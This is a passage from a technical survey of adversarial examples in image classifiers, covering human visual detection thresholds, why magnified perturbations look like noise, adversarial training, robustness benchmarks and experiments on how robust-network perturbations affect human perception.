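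Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the last layer of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how well the overlaps between class directions predicted the effect of attacks on the classes not involved. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions for the ten classes and 0.16 when it had 10. They calculated these correlations from successful attacks, so the wider networks were still vulnerable even though overlaps in that layer explained little about the attacks. The narrowest networks were also poor classifiers, with 58.7% accuracy against 89.3% for the widest. The researchers claim that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

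Stevinson and colleagues disagree with Ilyas and colleagues about where brittleness comes from. For Ilyas and colleagues, a pattern in the data is brittle whatever network learns it. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with those of other features. Their account also fits the idea that training leaves some directions unsettled. An attack activates features in combinations that almost never occur in natural images, so training put no pressure on the network to prevent the resulting interference.

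In an August 2026 preprint, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to combine the two. He proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop brittle features, which leaves fewer to store and so reduces superposition. He used the same kind of small network as Gorton and Lewis, with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. The strong features had 30 times the amplitude of the weak ones. At all four levels of feature activity he tried, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At two of those levels, a network with ordinary training dropped none.

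The set-up makes this outcome almost inevitable. The attack budget was 10% of the average input norm, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4, while a weak feature could never exceed 0.2. The attack could therefore overwhelm any weak feature, and a network gains little by storing a signal that an attacker can always replace. A harder test would use features of equal strength that differ only in how their directions overlap.

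## Why people overlook the perturbation and see noise when it is magnified

Brittle features and overlapping directions may explain a network's errors, but they don't explain why a person sees nothing wrong with the altered picture. Whether a person notices the change depends on how small a difference the eye can detect in a picture. The perturbation looks like static when magnified for other reasons, mainly how attacks compute it and how researchers display it.

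### The faintest patterns people can see

Vision scientists measure the limits of sight with detection experiments. *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (2025) describes one kind, in which a participant sees two intervals, one with a faint pattern and one without, and says which contained the pattern. The researchers vary the pattern's contrast, which is the difference between its light and dark parts relative to the average brightness. The threshold is the contrast at which the participant reaches a set score, such as 75% correct.

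The threshold depends on how fine the pattern is. Researchers measure fineness in cycles per degree, the number of light and dark pairs in one degree of the visual field (roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length). According to *How the window of visibility varies around polar angle*, people are typically most sensitive to patterns of medium fineness and need more contrast to see very fine or very broad ones. In *castleCSF*, Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024) combined measurements from 18 studies into one formula that also covers colour, brightness and pattern size.

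In *Visibility of Noise in Natural Images*, Winkler and Süsstrunk showed 13 observers two versions of each picture, one with noise and one without, and asked them to pick the noisy one. The pictures were grey, measured 400 by 400 pixels, and were viewed from a distance at which one degree of visual angle covered 30 pixels. Noise between 5 and 10 cycles per degree was easier to detect than unfiltered noise of the same energy, and noise between 10 and 20 was harder. *Determining Visibility Thresholds for Spatial and Spatiotemporal Chromatic Noise* (2019) reports a similar fall in sensitivity to fine colour noise, with no significant difference between colour channels.

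White noise, in which every pixel changes independently, consists mostly of fine patterns, because a grid of pixels can hold many more fine patterns than coarse ones. At 30 pixels per degree, about 65% of its energy is above 10 cycles per degree, and this rises to 91% for a viewer twice as far away. A perturbation that resembles white noise therefore has most of its energy in fine patterns that people see poorly.

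### How the picture hides the perturbation

A strong background can also hide a pattern that would be visible on plain grey, an effect called masking. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (2025) describes an exception in which a barely visible background can make a similar pattern easier to see. This advantage disappears if the background is noise.

Winkler and Süsstrunk found no such exception in their pictures, as noise was always easiest to detect on uniform grey. On their graph, the thresholds for white noise lie between 1 and about 32 grey levels, depending on the picture. A perturbation of 8/255 is eight grey levels, so whether people see it depends partly on what the picture contains.

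Winkler and Süsstrunk predicted the detection threshold from how much the brightness varied within small squares of about 9 by 9 pixels, using the square with the least variation in the noisy area. A tenfold increase in that square's variation raised the threshold about 5.5-fold for white noise, but only 2.9-fold for noise between 10 and 20 cycles per degree. This square predicted the threshold well because observers searched for the spot where the noise was easiest to see. When the researchers spread the noise over a wider area, observers needed more total noise energy to detect it, because the noise outside that spot did not help them.

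Masking also varies within a picture. *Visual masking in natural scenes* maps it in 30 natural pictures, with a threshold for each patch 1.9 degrees wide. The gradient sign method changes every value by the same amount, so a viewer is most likely to notice the change in a clear sky or on a blank wall. An attacker who wanted to fool people as well could make larger changes in grass or fur and smaller ones in plain areas.

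No norm can measure exactly how visible a perturbation is. A norm gives a perturbation the same size whatever picture it alters, but people's ability to detect it depends on the picture, as *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) points out. The paper still considers norms useful as a rough guide, because people often cannot see perturbations with a small enough norm.

### Equal norms and unequal visibility

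Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean norm of 12.2. Turning a 7 by 7 pixel patch from black to white changes 147 values by 1 each, which gives nearly the same norm, √147 or 12.1. Anyone would see the patch, even though it covers only a tenth of a percent of the picture, while the spread-out change is much harder to notice.

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured how large different changes had to be before people noticed them. Participants viewed photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels, and pressed a key to increase a change step by step until the picture looked just noticeably different. They could go back to the original at any time. Of 68 participants, 42 passed all the attention checks. Eight of the ten changes moved selected values towards mid-grey by equal amounts, and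 the other two followed attacks on Inception V3, a network for classifying photographs. The table gives median results for some of them, with norms calculated for pixel values between 0 and 1:

| Picture | Change | Grey levels per changed value | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red in 288 scattered pixels | 62 | 4.1 |
| Cat | Red in 288 pixels around the eyes | 37 | 2.5 |
| Cat | All colours in an 8 by 12 rectangle | 35 | 2.3 |
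| Cat | All colours in a 101 by 101 square | 12 | 8.2 |
| Panda | All colours in 96 scattered pixels | 31 | 2.1 |
| Panda | All colours in a 101 by 101 square | 6 | 4.1 |
| Panda | Every value in the picture | 9.5 | 19.3 |
| Panda | Gradient sign attack | 4.0 | about 8 |
| Macaw | Every value in the picture | 8.5 | 17.3 |
| Macaw | Many-step attack | 2.0 | 4.1 |

For the panda, the values in the last column range from 2.1 to 19.3. If people judged differences by the Euclidean norm, each picture would have a single value in that column.

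The two changes to red in the cat picture also rule out every other p-norm as a measure of how noticeable a change is. Both alter 288 values by the same amount, a, so for any p both have the norm a × 288^(1/p). If a p-norm predicted what people notice, they would have noticed both changes at the same a, but they noticed the one around the eyes at 37 grey levels and the scattered one at 62. Of all the measures tested, the norm with p = 3 came closest to people's judgements, though its value still varied a lot.

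Adversarial perturbations were not especially hard to notice for their size. In the macaw picture, people noticed the attack when it changed values by a root-mean-square of two grey levels, but they noticed a shift of every value towards mid-grey only at 8.5. People overlook adversarial perturbations largely because such small changes are enough to make networks fail. The attack that made a network label a panda as a gibbon changed each value by about one level, while participants in this experiment noticed a gradient sign attack on a panda only at four. They were also looking for changes and could compare the picture with the original, so someone who sees only the altered picture would probably miss even larger changes.

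### Whether people still recognise the object

A person can notice a perturbation and still name the object correctly. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether a limit on the norm guarantees that people will recognise the object. They showed 399 participants small pictures and asked them to choose one of ten labels. Some participants saw unaltered pictures, some saw pictures altered to fool only a network, and some saw pictures altered to fool people too. The percentages are of correct labels:

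| Pictures and limit | Unaltered | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, about 5% of pixels changed | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team edited the digits by hand to fool people. For the CIFAR-10 pictures, the researchers used an algorithm to make the altered picture either as similar to the original as possible or as different as possible, as measured by structural similarity. Perturbations within the same limit had very different effects, depending on their pattern.

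These limits are loose. In a CIFAR-10 picture, a Euclidean norm of 6 is a root-mean-square change of 28 grey levels, far above the smallest change people can notice. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller limit might make it impossible to fool people. A large norm also does not guarantee a visible difference. They cite a 32 by 32 picture that looked much the same after a slight rotation or shift, although its Euclidean distance from the original was at least 15.8.

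### Measures designed to match perception

Structural similarity compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two pictures, and a score of 1 means they are identical. In an example from Sharif and colleagues, it wrongly gives pictures of two different animals a higher score (0.89) than a picture and a noisy copy of it (0.77). In the experiment by Sen and colleagues, the score at which people noticed a difference varied with the kind of change made to the picture.

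*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) is more favourable to established quality measures. It had people score adversarial examples for visual quality, and concludes that norms are unsuitable but these measures are a solid alternative. The results are compatible, because a measure can rank distorted pictures better than a norm does and still have no single value at which every change becomes visible.

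Another way to measure the difference between two pictures is to compare a trained network's internal activations for them. Sen and colleagues tried this with the last hidden layer of Inception V3. At the point where people could just notice a change to the macaw picture, the median distance between activations was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for the many-step attack. This was a hard test for a learned distance, because the attack had been designed to fool that same network. A different network might have done better, but an attacker could target that one too.

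Newer networks share some properties of human sight. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* finds that two of the networks it tests, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, roughly match how quickly human thresholds rise with the strength of the background. The networks match people less well on faint patterns against plain backgrounds. The paper suggests that they had little chance to learn about such patterns because natural images contain few of them, but plenty of masking.

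### How often people spot an attack

Engineers often report the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, which restates the mean squared error in decibels. For values between 0 and 1 it is

$$\text{PSNR} = -10\,\log_{10}(\text{mean squared error})$$

so a higher figure means a smaller change. Baker, Summers and colleagues (2022), in *A psychophysical performance-based approach to the quality assessment of image processing algorithms*, measured how much white noise people need to detect it in 308 photographs, with and without software that removes noise. The software doubled the amount of noise people needed, but the thresholds in all conditions came out at about the same PSNR. The mean squared error may therefore be a fair average guide for noise of one kind, even though it fails for comparisons between different kinds of change.

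*Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* treats changes as imperceptible if the PSNR is above 40 decibels, a threshold taken from earlier work. This threshold corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 2.55 grey levels. Changing every value by 2/255 gives 42 decibels, which meets the threshold, but changing every value by 8/255 gives 30 decibels, with about ten times the squared error allowed.

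Studies disagree about whether people notice changes of 8/255. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) found that people detected small perturbations poorly, but that perturbations of 8/255 might be too noticeable to count as successful attacks. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which introduces an attack on models that process both images and text, reports much lower detection. Participants sorted 25 altered and 25 clean pictures, flagging 42% of the altered ones at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. But they also mislabelled more of the clean pictures at 8/255 than at 16/255, so part of the 27.4% may be guesswork.

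The attacks may also have produced different patterns. In a second test, ten participants each saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks with a maximum norm of 16/255. The researchers told them that half were altered and asked them to choose the 20 most altered, although all 40 had been altered. The participants chose 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to choose half of the pictures, these figures only rank the attacks, but they show that visibility varies a lot at the same maximum norm.

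### What turns the magnified perturbation into static

The perturbation looks like static partly because of the network. Any pattern on a grid of pixels is a sum of waves, and the Fourier transform gives the strength of each wave. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that perturbations for a standard network were spread evenly over all frequencies, as white noise is, so their values at neighbouring pixels were largely unrelated. If the network's gradient changed smoothly from one pixel to the next, a perturbation that followed it would consist mainly of broad, low-frequency waves.

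In the photographs that Baker and colleagues used, the strength of the waves fell by about 63% on average each time the frequency doubled. An evenly spread perturbation therefore has far more fine detail, relative to coarse shapes, than a photograph does.

The gradient sign method removes more of the structure. A gradient may have large entries on an animal's face and tiny ones in the background, which would leave a faint outline of the face. Taking the sign sets every value to plus or minus ε, so the outline disappears. It also weakens any similarity between neighbours. If two neighbouring entries follow a bell curve and have a correlation of ρ, their signs have a correlation of

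$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$$

so a correlation of 0.5 between the entries falls to 0.33 between their signs.

Finally, researchers have to magnify the perturbation to make it visible. If every red, green and blue value has moved up or down by one level, multiplying these changes by 127 and adding them to mid-grey makes each value nearly 0 or nearly 255. Each pixel is then close to one of eight colours, including black and white. The result is a field of brightly coloured specks, although the perturbation changed each value by only one level.

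### What high dimension adds

Geometry explains why a random perturbation has no recognisable shape. If we choose k mutually perpendicular patterns in advance, such as a light patch in one corner or a dark band across the middle, only about √(k/n) of a random perturbation's length typically lies within them, as in the theorem by Fawzi and colleagues. For k = 20 and n = 150,528, this is 1.2%, so a perturbation with a norm of 12.2 has a length of only about 0.14 within the 20 patterns.

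The formula also applies when a viewer is too far away to see single pixels. Suppose the viewer sees only the average colour of each block of 8 by 8 pixels. A 224 by 224 picture has 784 blocks and three colour channels, so k is 2,352 and √(k/n) is 1/8. Averaging then shrinks random changes of eight grey levels to about one.

None of this explains why an adversarial perturbation looks like noise, because an attacker does not choose its direction at random. The perturbation lies much more along the gradient than typical noise does, and it could contain visible shapes, depending on the gradient. For the linear model that Tanay and Griffin trained on pictures with one black or white half, the best attack shifts the brightness of that half almost evenly, which looks nothing like noise.

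### A perturbation made of words

Fawzi and colleagues fooled a deep network by hiding "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in a picture. When magnified, the perturbation looks like overlapping writing, so a perturbation can fool a network without looking like noise.

A perturbation built only from copies of these words has to be longer for the attack to succeed. With one available direction for every 228 dimensions, the formula √(n/m) predicts a perturbation about 15 times as long as the smallest possible one. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that the formula applies only roughly here, because copies of words are not random directions. People still overlooked this longer perturbation because its contrast was too low to see, although its structure would have been easy to recognise at higher contrast.

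### The frequencies that attacks use

Adversarial perturbations for a standard network contain more fine detail than photographs do. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* argues that blurring or compressing the picture to remove this detail cannot make a network robust, because an attacker can use coarser patterns instead. Many engineers have tried these defences because they assumed that perturbations consist mainly of fine detail.

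Later work supports the view that no single range of frequencies is responsible. According to *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023), the frequencies in a perturbation closely match those to which the attacked network is most sensitive. This sensitivity peaks at medium and high frequencies for standard ImageNet networks and at low frequencies for adversarially trained ones. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also found that attacks on robust networks shift towards low frequencies, which is one reason such perturbations can begin to look like objects.

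The frequencies to which a network is sensitive also depend on the dataset. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* reports that standard networks for CIFAR-10 are sensitive to both low and high frequencies, while those for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, are much more vulnerable at low ones. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) split pictures into coarse and fine parts, then split the coarse part again. Across three datasets and four networks, attacks changed the finer portion of the coarse part most. The paper measured each part's change relative to its original content, so its results can't be compared directly with measurements of the perturbation alone. It also could not completely separate the perturbation from the picture.

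An attacker can choose the frequencies as well. *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) describes an attack that limits the strength of each wave instead of the change to each pixel. It can change fine details or make broad changes across the whole picture, but the changes to fine details can be smaller and still succeed. The attack in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) makes its changes inside an image generator, which turns them into smooth patterns. Its perturbations are much more concentrated at low frequencies than those from attacks that change pixels directly.

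## Robust models and experiments with human observers

A perturbation that follows a network's gradient looks like noise only if the gradient does. Training the network differently can change the gradient without changing n, the number of values in the input. Networks trained to resist attacks often produce perturbations that don't look like noise, so dimension alone doesn't explain the noise seen with other networks of the same n. People also respond differently to perturbations made with these attack-resistant networks.

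### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a network on attacked pictures. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, call it one of the most effective defences on standard benchmarks and write it as one search inside another:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

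Here θ stands for the network's parameters, N for the number of training pictures and L for the loss. For each picture, the inner search looks for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer search adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on these worst cases. Each adjustment changes the worst cases, so the training program must keep recomputing them.

Nobody can solve the inner search exactly for a deep network, so engineers approximate it with repeated gradient sign steps, bringing the perturbation back within the limit after each step. Huang and colleagues take ten steps per picture on CIFAR-10, which makes training take roughly ten times as much computation. They also mention robust overfitting, in which a network becomes less robust on test pictures while its loss on the training pictures is still falling.

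For a linear classifier, the inner search has an exact solution. Write the correct label as y = 1 or y = −1, so that ys is positive if the score s has the right sign. The worst perturbation lowers ys by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. As Goodfellow and colleagues showed, the loss of logistic regression on the attacked picture is then

$$\ln\left(1+e^{-ys+\varepsilon(|w_1|+\dots+|w_n|)}\right)$$

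Adversarial training makes every weight add to the loss in proportion to its size, so training keeps a weight only if it helps enough to offset that increase. In the digits with a grey border, for example, adversarial training pushes the useless border weights towards zero, which closes off directions that ordinary training leaves open to an attacker.

### Weak patterns and strong ones

Adversarial training also removes useful weights. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) explain why with an artificial task. Each input has one strong value, which equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise, and d weak values, drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

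Suppose p is 95%, d is 3,072 and η is 3/√d, or 0.054. A single weak value has the right sign only 52% of the time. The average of all 3,072 has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who shifts every weak value by 2η, or 0.108, moves that mean three standard deviations to the wrong side, and a classifier that uses the average is right only 0.1% of the time. The strong value is 1 or −1, so the same shift cannot change its sign, and a classifier that uses only this value is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

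Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can avoid this trade-off in their task. If a classifier errs on a share δ of unaltered inputs, its accuracy under an attack of size 2η is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

Higher dimension makes weak patterns more useful to a classifier but also more fragile. With 150,528 weak values, η can fall to 0.0077 without loss of accuracy, and the attacker needs a shift of only 0.015. A classifier that ignores the weak values is unaffected. The trade-off also depends on the strong value being wrong 5% of the time. If some robust pattern in photographs were always right, a network could be both accurate and robust, so the theorem does not show that the trade-off is unavoidable for real images.

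### Perturbations that resemble the target class

Tsipras and colleagues compared the gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks on digits, CIFAR-10 pictures and photographs. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients followed the edges and other visible features of the object. When they attacked the adversarially trained networks with large perturbations, the pictures took on features of the wrong class.

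The perturbations that fool robust networks are usually larger, and so easier to see. But size cannot explain the difference in the gradients, because the researchers computed them at the unaltered picture. Both kinds of network also receive the same number of values, n, so the noise-like appearance of an ordinary perturbation depends on how the network learned and not only on n.

*Which Models Have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation for such gradients based on the surface near which photographs lie. A gradient can be split into a part along this surface and a part leading away from it. Adversarial training penalises both, but the part along the surface also helps the network separate the classes, while the part leading away contributes little, so training shrinks it. The remaining gradient points mostly towards other plausible pictures,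 and a step along it changes something a person would recognise.

In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) also found such gradients in networks defended by randomized smoothing rather than adversarial training. This fits the explanation by Srinivas and colleagues, since strong random noise moves a picture almost entirely off the surface.

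### How robust the best classifiers are

A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if the network labels it correctly under every permitted perturbation. Researchers cannot try them all, so they run strong attacks and count the pictures on which every attack fails. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this count gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may succeed on some of those pictures.

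RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack and also records lower results from other attacks. These are some of its entries for CIFAR-10 with a maximum norm of 8/255:

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| With extra unlabelled pictures, 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
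| With 50 million generated pictures, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| With 300 million generated pictures, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

All five networks classify pictures with 3,072 values. Dimension cannot account for the difference between 0% and 73.71%.

The 2024 network was still first on the leaderboard in April 2026. Another entry had scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced its score to 73.10%. A vision transformer in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reached 74.97% in the researchers' own AutoAttack test but was not on the leaderboard.

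Wu and colleagues also show that robustness depends heavily on the training data. They trained the same network design on different mixtures of real and generated pictures and attacked it with 40 gradient steps. Robust accuracy rose from 56.9% with only the original CIFAR-10 training set to 73.8% with nine generated pictures for every real one, and accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 77.2% to 94.4%. This supports the view that training examples leave much of a network's behaviour undetermined, although the generator was itself trained on CIFAR-10 pictures.

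For ImageNet photographs, researchers usually allow perturbations of only 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 62.12% as the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench. That network has the same kind of added component as the CIFAR-10 network that scored 75.28% and then 73.10%, and a stronger attack might lower its score too. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3% for a transformer without that component, but on only 1,000 pictures, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. We cannot use the gap between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to measure the effect of dimension, since ImageNet has 100 times as many classes and half the perturbation budget.

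Robust networks also make more mistakes on unaltered pictures. Bunzel compared the 30 adversarially trained ImageNet networks on RobustBench with standard networks of the same design and found that the robust ones were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate. Papers on robust networks seldom report this loss of accuracy, because they mostly compare one robust network with another.

### A predicted ceiling

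The network that leads the CIFAR-10 table comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024). They measured how robust accuracy grows with network size and the amount of training data, then extended the curves, which level off at about 90%. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with provable robustness, training the leading network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and approaching the plateau would take about 10³⁰, roughly a billion times as many.

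Bartoldson and colleagues also showed people some of the attacked pictures that had fooled their network. From this small study, they estimate that human accuracy would level off near 90% too, because some attacked pictures no longer match their original labels. Part of the remaining gap may therefore come from the test, which still scores answers against those labels.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) makes a similar observation about a network for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. When an attack of at most 8/255 succeeded, the perturbation "not infrequently" changed what people saw in the same way. This observation comes from looking through examples, not from a controlled experiment. If it holds generally, researchers need a different test for the most robust networks, because a limit of 8/255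 no longer guarantees that the right answer stays the same.

### Models that process pictures and text

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, usually contain an image encoder similar to the classifiers above. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) compare three versions of one such model, LLaVA-v1.5, on captioning and question answering. Under attack at 4/255, the average score was 1.0 for the ordinary version, 20.1 for a version with an adversarially fine-tuned encoder, and 61.5 for one with adversarial training throughout.

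The attacks on these models also looked different. In one example, the researchers tried to make the models label a soccer ball as a cube. The perturbation that fooled the ordinary model looked like noise and left the ball round, while the one that fooled the most robust model gave the ball flat sides and corners. When the researchers added an instruction that the ball was round, the attack succeeded only after producing a more convincing cube.

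Longer reasoning did not make up for the lack of a robust encoder. McDonald and colleagues cite earlier tests in which pictures altered to fool Google's Bard also misled a version of OpenAI's o1 in 46% of cases, and in 39% when it used the most computation tested. In their own tests, another reasoning model gained little from extra computation until they made its encoder more robust. In their example of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the robust version mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning, while the ordinary version stated that there was none and gave the wrong answer. These models are older than the leading ones of 2026, so their scores don't show how robust the newest systems are.

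### Brief viewing

If robust networks respond to patterns that people also use, some perturbations may also influence people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They added a stage to several networks to imitate how human vision blurs away from the centre of gaze, then made perturbations that fooled these networks at once. The perturbations had a maximum norm of 32/255, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

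Participants saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second, followed by high-contrast patterns that interrupted further processing. They then had to choose quickly between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". They made more mistakes when the perturbation favoured the wrong label than when the researchers added the same perturbation upside down. Flipping the perturbation changes neither its norm nor how fine its detail is, so general damage to the picture cannot explain the difference.

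In another condition, the picture showed neither of the two objects that participants could choose between. They chose the label favoured by the perturbation more often than chance. But they had to choose one of two wrong answers, so this preference does not mean that they saw the object they chose.

The time limit also matters, because people sometimes misidentify even unaltered pictures that they see so briefly, and a perturbation can change an already uncertain choice. The experiment therefore shows that networks and early human vision share some sensitivity, but not that a person with time to look would make the same mistake.

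### Small perturbations without a time limit

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They showed participants two altered copies of one picture side by side. For a picture of a vase, one copy might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and participants chose which looked more like a cat. They picked the copy perturbed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than two grey levels.

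The bias is real but much weaker than a network's change of label. Suppose people choose the expected copy 55% of the time. This could happen if the perturbation decided the choice in 10% of trials and people guessed in the rest. It could also happen if the perturbation had a slight effect every time. In the standard model of such choices, a person's impression of each copy varies at random, and the chance of choosing the expected one is

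$$\Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve and d′ is the average shift in the impression, in standard deviations. For 55%, the shift is only 0.18. A participant could make such choices all day and still call every picture a vase.

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* reports a survey in which 330 people saw examples of a strong and a barely visible perturbation, then judged whether single pictures had been altered. This task measures whether people notice a perturbation, while Veerabadran and colleagues measured which way it biased people's comparisons of two copies of a picture. A person could be poor at noticing perturbations and still show that bias, especially with both copies on the screen.

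### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess which label a machine had given a picture. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as an object although they show nothing recognisable. With two labels to choose from and no time limit, people picked the machine's label about three quarters of the time in the first experiment.

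People can guess a network's label for an image without perceiving the image as the network does. If the options are "baseball" and "teapot", a person can match a pattern of red curves to the stitching on a baseball without seeing a ball. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the original data and ran five further experiments. They found that agreement between people and the network was much weaker and more variable than Zhou and Firestone had reported, and depended on the choice of images and the design of the experiment. For some well-known methods of making adversarial images, people showed no agreement with the network.

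Most of these pictures are also not small changes to ordinary images, so they do not fit the definition of an adversarial perturbation. They reveal something about the patterns that networks associate with a label, but very little about why people overlook a change of a few grey levels.

### Perturbations made with robust networks

In *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) provide the clearest comparison by holding the size of the perturbation fixed and varying the network used to make it. They added perturbations with a Euclidean norm of up to 30 to photographs of animals, showed each image for about a fifth of a second and asked people to name the category. Perturbations made with standard networks hardly affected people's answers. Perturbations of the same norm made with robust networks often changed them, and could steer them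 towards a category the researchers had chosen.

A norm of 30 in a 224 by 224 picture is a root-mean-square change of about 20 grey levels. That is ten times the smallest perturbations that Veerabadran and colleagues used, and two and a half times the usual 8/255. People can see a change of this size, and depending on its pattern, it looks like noise or like parts of another animal.

This experiment separates the effect of dimension from that of the model better than the others do. The number of values per picture, the norm of the perturbations and the viewing conditions were all the same, yet the effect on people depended on how the network was trained. People therefore ignore small changes in most directions of a high-dimensional space but respond strongly to changes in a few, and robust networks can help researchers find those few.

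*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) extends the comparison to recordings of brain activity. It tests models of the brain regions that respond most to faces, bodies and scenes, and finds brain-like directions in the models built on robust networks but not in those built on standard ones. The perturbations were too faint for people to notice in a pilot test. The paper states that nobody knows how such targeted patterns affect the brain, so the result concerns how well the models match recorded responses rather than what people perceive.

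### Where robust networks and people disagree

Resisting perturbations near photographs does not make a network classify images elsewhere in image space as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this by using an image generator to search for pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, with one classifying a picture as, for example, a "lion" and the other as a "race car". The generator kept the pictures object-like, and the search was not limited to images close to a photograph.

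The researchers made 1,008 such pictures with four robust ImageNet networks. Sixty people took part, and ten judged each picture, with no time limit, by choosing between the two labels and reporting how sure they were. The table shows how often different predictions matched an individual's choice:

| Prediction from | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A network, on pictures made to divide it from another | 48.6–51.3% |
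| The same four networks, on pictures made with the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks, on all pictures | 60.7–73.2% |
| The majority of the other people | about 85–87% |

The first row is less striking than it looks, because the average over the four networks had to be about 50%. The two networks gave opposite answers, so every human choice agreed with exactly one of them. One network could still have matched people's choices much more often than the rest. Reznik and colleagues simulated a network that matched those choices as well as possible, and it reached about 86%. None of the four came close to that, even on pictures all ten people agreed about.

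The 17 other networks provide better evidence, because the researchers did not use them to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often, but all 17 came from the top of the same leaderboard, so the researchers could have missed a weak relationship.

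Earlier work with simpler pictures found more agreement. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Golan and colleagues made pictures that a standard network and a robust one classified differently. People tended to agree with the robust network. Pictures that two robust networks classified differently were often unrecognisable. Adversarial training seems to move a network's categories closer to people's without making them the same. This fits Salvatore and colleagues' finding that even the most robust networks accept many images that people would not.

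People also disagree about what some pictures show. For *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), researchers generated 20,000 digit-like pictures that left one network undecided or that two networks classified differently, and asked 400 people to name the digit. After excluding 154 participants who failed attention checks, they used the remaining answers to compile a set of digits on which people disagreed. Such pictures may have no single human answer that a network should match.

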